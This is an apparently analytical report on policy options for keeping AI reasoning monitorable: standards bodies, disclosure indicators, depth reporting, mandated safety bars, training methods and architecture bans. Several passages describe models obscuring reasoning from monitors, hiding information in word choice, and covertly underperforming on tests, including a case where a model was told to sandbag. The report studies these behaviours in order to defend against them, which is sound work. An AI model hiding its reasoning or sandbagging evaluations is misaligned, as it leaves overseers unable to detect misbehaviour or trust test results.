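OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also planning a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who in July proposed an American organisation, funded mostly by the industry, that would test the most powerful systems before release. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which US brokers regulate themselves. The article does not say whether the tests would cover monitorability. If they did, every member could take the same test,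 which would make their scores comparable.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. His complaint deserves attention for rules on architecture. If a small company's only advantage were a cheap model that reasoned in activations, a rule against such models written by its three largest competitors would protect monitoring but also remove a rival.

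### Agreements, national rules and treaties

*Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo, September 2025), published a year before Astra, described the loss of written reasoning as a coordination problem. All developers might be better off if everyone kept written reasoning, but each might drop it for fear that a rival would do so first.

Suppose two developers each choose between written and latent reasoning. The table gives the first developer's profit in invented units, and the second developer is in the same position.

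| First developer's choice | Rival keeps written reasoning | Rival switches to latent reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps written reasoning | 10 | 6 |
| Switches to latent reasoning | 13 | 8 |

The first developer earns more by switching, whether the rival holds back (13 instead of 10) or also switches (8 instead of 6). The rival reasons the same way, so both switch and earn 8 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had held back. They earn less when both switch, perhaps because customers trust agents less when nobody can monitor them.

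A developer gains at most 3 by switching, so an expected penalty above 3 removes the incentive to switch. If inspectors catch only half of the developers that switch, the penalty itself has to exceed 6. Better inspection and larger penalties are therefore partly interchangeable.

Delaney and colleagues consider three ways to coordinate. Companies could make a voluntary agreement, which might be enough if keeping written reasoning puts them at little disadvantage. A government could require advanced models to have monitorable reasoning, or refuse to buy models without it. If research would then move abroad, governments would need an international agreement.

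Which of these is necessary depends on the "monitorability tax". Delaney and colleagues use the term more broadly than OpenAI, to mean everything a developer gives up to stay monitorable, and they compare this with the benefit to society.

Nobody knows how much efficiency developers would give up by keeping reasoning legible. The team asked an informal sample of technical safety researchers how much more efficient latent reasoning would be by the time AI reaches general human ability. The median answer was ten times, but answers varied hugely. One member of the team guessed that coordination would probably fail if the advantage exceeded about three times. The published results are far lower. The full-bandwidth transformer matched a standard transformer trained on about 1.5 times as much text, and only in small models. A voluntary agreement is at least plausible if the advantage stays near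 1.5 times, but even a treaty might not hold if it grows to ten.

The paper also sketches ways to verify compliance and recommends that governments build the capacity to do so before they need it, which would cost relatively little even if no rule followed. Checking a treaty would be much harder than checking a promise to a domestic auditor, because a model's architecture exists only in its code and weights, and each country would have to let foreigners examine its companies' most valuable secrets. Delaney and colleagues also want outside researchers to work on monitoring the next generation of architectures, in case the attempt to preserve the current ones fails.

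### Publishing monitorability scores

Davies and Guest made a more modest proposal in July 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference. In the original version of *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, they asked developers to let outsiders read raw reasoning and to publish four indicators. Davies and Bearman updated the proposal in November, after Astra's release. They count access as a fifth indicator and extend it to architectural details, because a model can write a chain of thought and still do much of its reasoning outside it.

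The last column of the table gives their rating of what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclosed up to mid-October. On each indicator, all three received the same rating.

| Indicator | What a developer would disclose | Rating of all three |
|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Raw reasoning and relevant design details, to qualified outsiders | Partial |
| Naturalness | How easily a person can follow the reasoning, from 0 to 4 | Partial |
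| Faithfulness | Results from several kinds of test, before and after later training | Partial |
| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that the monitoring system misses | Partial |
| Uplift | How much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with actions alone | Full |

A naturalness score would show when a model's English starts to drift. Another language model would assign the score, after researchers had checked its ratings against people's. In a recent report on misbehaving agents, OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" beside excerpts from the agents' reasoning, presumably because readers could not follow the originals.

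Faithfulness needs several tests because reasoning can mislead in different ways. A model may settle on an answer first and justify it afterwards, which the hint experiments can detect. It may also need the extra tokens for computation that has little to do with the words in them. To test for this at the bank, researchers could edit the model's reasoning partway through, changing the applicant's existing loan payments from €900 to €500, and see whether the recommendation changes. A model may also hide information in its choice of words. If its performance falls when researchers paraphrase the reasoning, it was relying partly on the exact wording.

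Uplift is easy to misread on its own. Suppose a monitor catches 75 per cent of bad loan decisions when it reads everything and 30 per cent when it sees only actions, an uplift of 45 points. The uplift could fall to 15 points because the first figure dropped to 45 per cent, meaning the reasoning had become less useful, or because the second rose to 60 per cent, which would be an improvement. Davies and Bearman therefore want developers to report results for each type of monitor separately.

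They chose the indicators from 21 candidates, scoring each from 1 to 5 for informativeness, technical readiness, ease of outside verification, ease of reporting, and companies' likely willingness. They defined only scores 1 and 5, and acknowledge that the rankings are rough.

Their audit is less encouraging than their summary of it, because it rates four of the five indicators as never fully reported by any of the three companies. They conclude that reporting the full set is feasible because at least one developer has already reported each indicator, but this counts partial reports. A "partial" rating typically means that a company tested only one area, published the result in a research paper instead of a system card, or gave summaries instead of raw data.

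Governments, accredited researchers, independent verification organisations or evaluators working inside the companies could check the scores if they had the raw reasoning. METR has already received internal models and their chains of thought from several developers for a pilot risk assessment. The direct cost would be low, since companies already publish system cards. Giving evaluators access to the reasoning is harder, because rivals could train their own models on leaked reasoning, and the text sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

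Companies could still game the scores. Davies and Bearman do not prescribe particular tests, partly so that nobody can train a model to pass them, but this lets each company choose a test that suits it. They also say that different methods make current results hard to compare. A standards body could solve these problems by keeping a common test secret and changing it regularly.

A company can also publish a bad score and still release the model. OpenAI reported Astra's decline and released it despite heavy criticism. Davies and Bearman accept this as evidence that reputational pressure may not be enough.

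### Verified reports of opaque serial depth

Outsiders can see from scores that something has changed, but the argument about Astra was over why it had changed. Redwood Research proposes that companies regularly report their models' opaque serial depth, which limits how much a model can compute between readable points, and have outsiders verify the figures.

The reports would cover every general-purpose model, including research prototypes, that is at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. A company could sell only ordinary 100-layer models while developing one that takes 500 continuous thoughts before it writes anything. A report on only its products would omit that model, but a report on all its near-frontier models would show that one had about 500 times the depth of the others, while the company could still drop the design fairly easily.

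The verifier would not have to see the design. Redwood suggests that interviews with employees could be enough if the employees also had a way to tell the verifier when the company's report was false. This protects secrets well, but it relies on people who know the design and are willing to contradict their employer. Few engineers understand a prototype, and they may own a lot of the company's stock, which would give them a financial reason to stay silent.

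Because depth is an incomplete measure, companies would also track whether ability without written reasoning grows faster than general ability. Suppose that, in the past, each 10-point rise in the general score came with a 5-point rise in the score without written reasoning. If a new architecture raised the general score by 10 points and the score without written reasoning by 15, it would have improved hidden reasoning three times as much as usual. The same comparison for Astra could have tested OpenAI's claim that recurrent depth had only a minor effect.

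About every six months, companies would also publish their evidence on monitorability, and outside experts would review the unredacted results and run their own experiments. This would require many more resources than interviews, because the experts would need access to unreleased models and a great deal of computing power. Their findings would also be out of date if the next model came out first.

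Redwood also wants each company to publish a policy that identifies the architectures it considers risky, the evidence that would show they are acceptable, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. Each company would also disclose roughly how much of its research goes into these architectures. This policy would require OpenAI to specify the limit it has left undefined, though not necessarily a strict one, since Redwood's plan sets no maximum depth.

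### Mandatory safety bars and bills in Congress

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a voluntary policy that calls for stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki proposes turning such policies into "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Until then, he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. He does not say how monitorable a model would have to be to meet these bars.

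Setting that number would raise a statistical problem. Suppose a model may be released only if a monitor catches at least 70 per cent of its misbehaviour, and a test contains 40 cases. A measured rate of 75 per cent would have a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 40) ≈ 0.13

or 13 points either way, so the regulator could not tell whether the model had passed. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take almost 300 cases, and realistic ones are hard to produce.

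Many safety policies apply stricter safeguards only after a model shows dangerous abilities. A model could avoid those safeguards by deliberately performing badly on tests. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform covertly on tests and concluded that it probably could not reliably catch the model if the model tried this. Such policies work only if testers can trust the results, and Astra's case suggests that this trust depends partly on monitorability.

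A bar would cause delay. Pachocki gives the best argument against accepting that delay, which is that defenders need powerful models to secure software and infrastructure before attackers get similar ones. Still, he believes no laboratory can responsibly continue at full speed for much longer.

Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind address architecture more directly. As Davies and Bearman summarise their proposal, they would preserve transparent architectures through companies' commitments or possibly regulation, and require developers to show that any move away from written reasoning has not made a model harder to monitor. This would reverse the usual burden of proof, which requires outsiders to show that a new design is harmful, often without knowing what it is. The developer would instead need something like the DiffusionGemma audit before using the design.

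On 9 September, US Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to ask how the company had assessed whether "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth" would affect oversight and record-keeping. He requested an answer by 24 September. In the letter, he also promoted his Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which he says would require independent audits, but he did not call for a limit on recurrent depth.

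A draft bill in the House, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), has a part on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. Provisions like these could apply to latent reasoning without mentioning it. Verifiers with the power to examine architecture could provide much of what Redwood wants, and protected employees could more easily correct a false report.

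Duball reports that in September Trump still opposed a federal law and Congress was at an impasse. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that technological change had made a House task force's earlier proposals obsolete. A law about chains of thought could also become obsolete if it described today's models too closely.

### Training models to write informative reasoning

A developer could also try to make written reasoning more useful. The usual advice is to reward only the answer during training, not the reasoning, because a model penalised for bad thoughts may learn to hide them.

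*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that a model's reasoning can become misleading even if the monitor used in training is shown only the output. One cause is that training a model to give safe-looking answers also leads it to produce safe-looking reasoning. The other is that each token depends on the ones before it, so safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking answer more likely. When training rewards the answer, it also reinforces the reasoning that led to it. The paper introduces two countermeasures that improved the balance between monitorability and performance.

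The choice of training tasks also affects monitorability. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* follows open models through reinforcement learning and reports that tasks of medium difficulty raised monitorability, while very hard ones barely helped. Training with longer texts could reduce the gains even when it improved the model's performance. Frontier developers have strong reasons to train on long, hard tasks, so their models may not become more monitorable in this way.

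*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* takes a more direct approach and rewards reasoning for being informative. Its starting point is mutual information, which measures how much reading the reasoning R reduces uncertainty about the output Y:

I(R; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

H(Y) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the output before reading the reasoning, and H(Y | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. If the bank's model refuses half of all applications, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about each recommendation. If the reasoning lets a reader predict the recommendation correctly 9 times in 10, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning supplies about 0.53 bits.

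A monitor can't learn anything about the output from reasoning that supplies no information about it. But a high score is not enough, because reasoning that consisted only of the word "refuse" would supply the whole bit of information about the output and reveal nothing about the applicant's address. A monitor may also miss information in the text or draw the wrong conclusion from what it finds.

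The paper tests two training methods. The first rewards the model when a monitor that reads its reasoning reaches the correct verdict, so it requires examples where researchers already know the answer. The second rewards mutual information between the reasoning and the output, and needs no such examples. In experiments, the second method kept models from obscuring their reasoning even when they were trained against a monitor, and it reduced cheating on badly designed tasks.

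Both methods put pressure on the chain of thought, which OpenAI tries to avoid, but here a model loses reward for hiding what it is doing. The bank's developer could use the first method to reward reasoning that revealed whether the address had influenced the decision. But this covers only the influences someone thought to include, so a model could learn to disclose the influence of addresses but not of surnames.

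An auditor would struggle to verify that a company had trained its model this way. Davies and Bearman think it is hard for outsiders to check whether training put pressure on the chain of thought, and they expect companies to keep such details secret. The auditor could instead test the finished model on influences the developer had not used in training. The developer would pay for the extra training and probably for longer reasoning.

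*Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes teaching a model to stop its forward pass early on tokens that are easy to predict. This is the opposite of looping, and it leaves the model less room to compute without writing. If a 100-layer model stopped at layer 60, a calculation that needs 3,000 consecutive layers would take at least 50 tokens instead of 30. The method is still a proposal, and it might leave the full depth available on difficult tokens, where hidden reasoning matters most.

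### Is written reasoning worth protecting?

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued in September that written reasoning was always going to be too fragile to support AI safety in the long run, and that strategies which require it to stay legible will fail. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that the eventual failure of a useful tool is no reason to break it early, particularly without a replacement. He added that researchers can measure how much to rely on written reasoning.

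Shavit's reply works well for disclosure rules. A published catch rate becomes more valuable as monitoring gets more fragile, because it shows when to stop relying on monitoring. Achiam's objection is stronger against a permanent ban on latent architectures. If OpenAI is right that Astra became harder to monitor mainly because it is more capable, ordinary transformers would eventually become harder to monitor too. A ban would then reduce performance and do very little to preserve monitoring.

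Temporary protection could be risky, according to *Policy Options*, because an agreement might hold for a few years and then collapse. Developers would suddenly apply all their computing power to architectures they had avoided, and abilities could jump faster than anyone could prepare for. But researchers would have had a few more years to study models whose reasoning they could read. *Policy Options* leaves open which consideration matters more, though it still favours trying to preserve written reasoning.

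### Trade secrets and the cost of holding back

Achiam also warned that publishing technical methods helps other developers catch up, and that only an extraordinary public interest could justify it. Redwood Research accepts that its plan would reveal some intellectual property but thinks the public interest is strong enough to justify this. Rivals would learn little about a modest change from a single depth figure. If a company reported that its new model had 1.8 times the depth of its previous one, they might guess that it used loops, but not which layers it repeated or how it trained them.

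A figure of 500 times would reveal far more. Every competitor would learn that continuous thoughts work in a frontier model, which might be the company's most valuable secret. Disclosure would therefore hurt the company most when the public has most reason to want it. The company could report such a figure to an auditor alone, as long as people trusted the auditor to raise the alarm.

Secrecy also makes public debate less informed. For several hours after The Information's story, researchers debated whether OpenAI had abandoned written reasoning while knowing almost nothing about the design. The policy writer Dean Ball compared this to arguing about companies' finances on social media instead of reading audited accounts. He wants legislation that would let independent experts examine architectural decisions and report to the government and the public.

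The hardest objection for a company's managers is that if they hold back alone, they will just lose the market to a rival. Micah Carroll, who works on safety at OpenAI, gave a partial answer, arguing that a misaligned model can do more damage as its abilities grow, so monitorability will soon limit how quickly a responsible developer can proceed. A developer that gives up written reasoning may be unable to use its own agents safely. This risk lowers the 13 in the table, but it won't deter a company that underestimates the danger or expects somebody else to bear the losses.

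Countries face the same problem. Strict American rules could push research abroad or leave the field to China. A country can limit this by applying its rules to every model sold there, wherever it was built, as the EU does. That gives foreign developers a reason to comply but has no effect on models they use only internally. Open-weight models pose a different difficulty. Anyone can calculate their depth, but people with enough computing power can also add loops to them.

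### Would a ban freeze the design of models?

A badly written ban could cover models that don't come close to reasoning in continuous thoughts. A rule against recurrence might cover Kimi-K3, and a simple depth limit might cover DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DiffusionGemma would have looked unacceptable before its audit, judged by its design alone.

At the current rate of growth, ordinary models would reach even a generous limit of twice today's depth in about three and a half years, without any added loops. A regulator could raise the limit regularly, but companies would lobby for each increase. The regulator could instead prohibit only designs whose hidden computation can keep growing without additional text. This would allow a few loops but not 500 continuous thoughts. Neel Nanda drew a similar distinction after the Astra news, saying that a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers did not worry him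 much, but a gradual slide towards a large number of loops did.

Shah and Dragan's approach leaves more room for new designs, because a developer could use any architecture it had shown to be monitorable. Its weakness is that the evidence for monitorability may be inconclusive. Even the DiffusionGemma audit revealed little about reasoning within a single canvas. A regulator would have had to block the model for lack of conclusive evidence or accept the published results without knowing how much reasoning the model could do between drafts.
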